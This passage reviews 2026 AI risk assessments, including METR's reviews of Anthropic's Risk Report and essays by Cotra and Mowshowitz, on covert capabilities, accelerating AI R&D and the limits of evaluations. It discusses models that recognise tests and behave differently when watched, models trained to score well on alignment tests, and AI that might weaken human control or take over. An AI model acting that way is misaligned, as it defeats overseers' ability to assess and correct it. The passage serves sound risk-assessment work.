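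METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is a much better reason for reassurance than "it only predicts tokens", because it concerns what particular models could do in July 2026. But the claim becomes weaker as models improve, so it is very important to measure their abilities well.

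METR's tests in June couldn't set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do because METR didn't have enough hard tasks ready. Using other information as well, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

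*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a second METR report from the same day. The report estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

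One successful test proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt, gave the model too little time or withheld a tool it needed. In August 2026 Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it greatly improved a related result. Within three months it was clear that this failure had not marked the limit of what Claude could contribute. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something has to rely on failures like that one.

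Anthropic's report lists further limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities may change suddenly with scale. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

A model's tendencies are even harder to measure than its abilities. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether more powerful AI systems would try to weaken people's control over them or take over completely. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra was writing after a series of misalignment incidents. After those incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.
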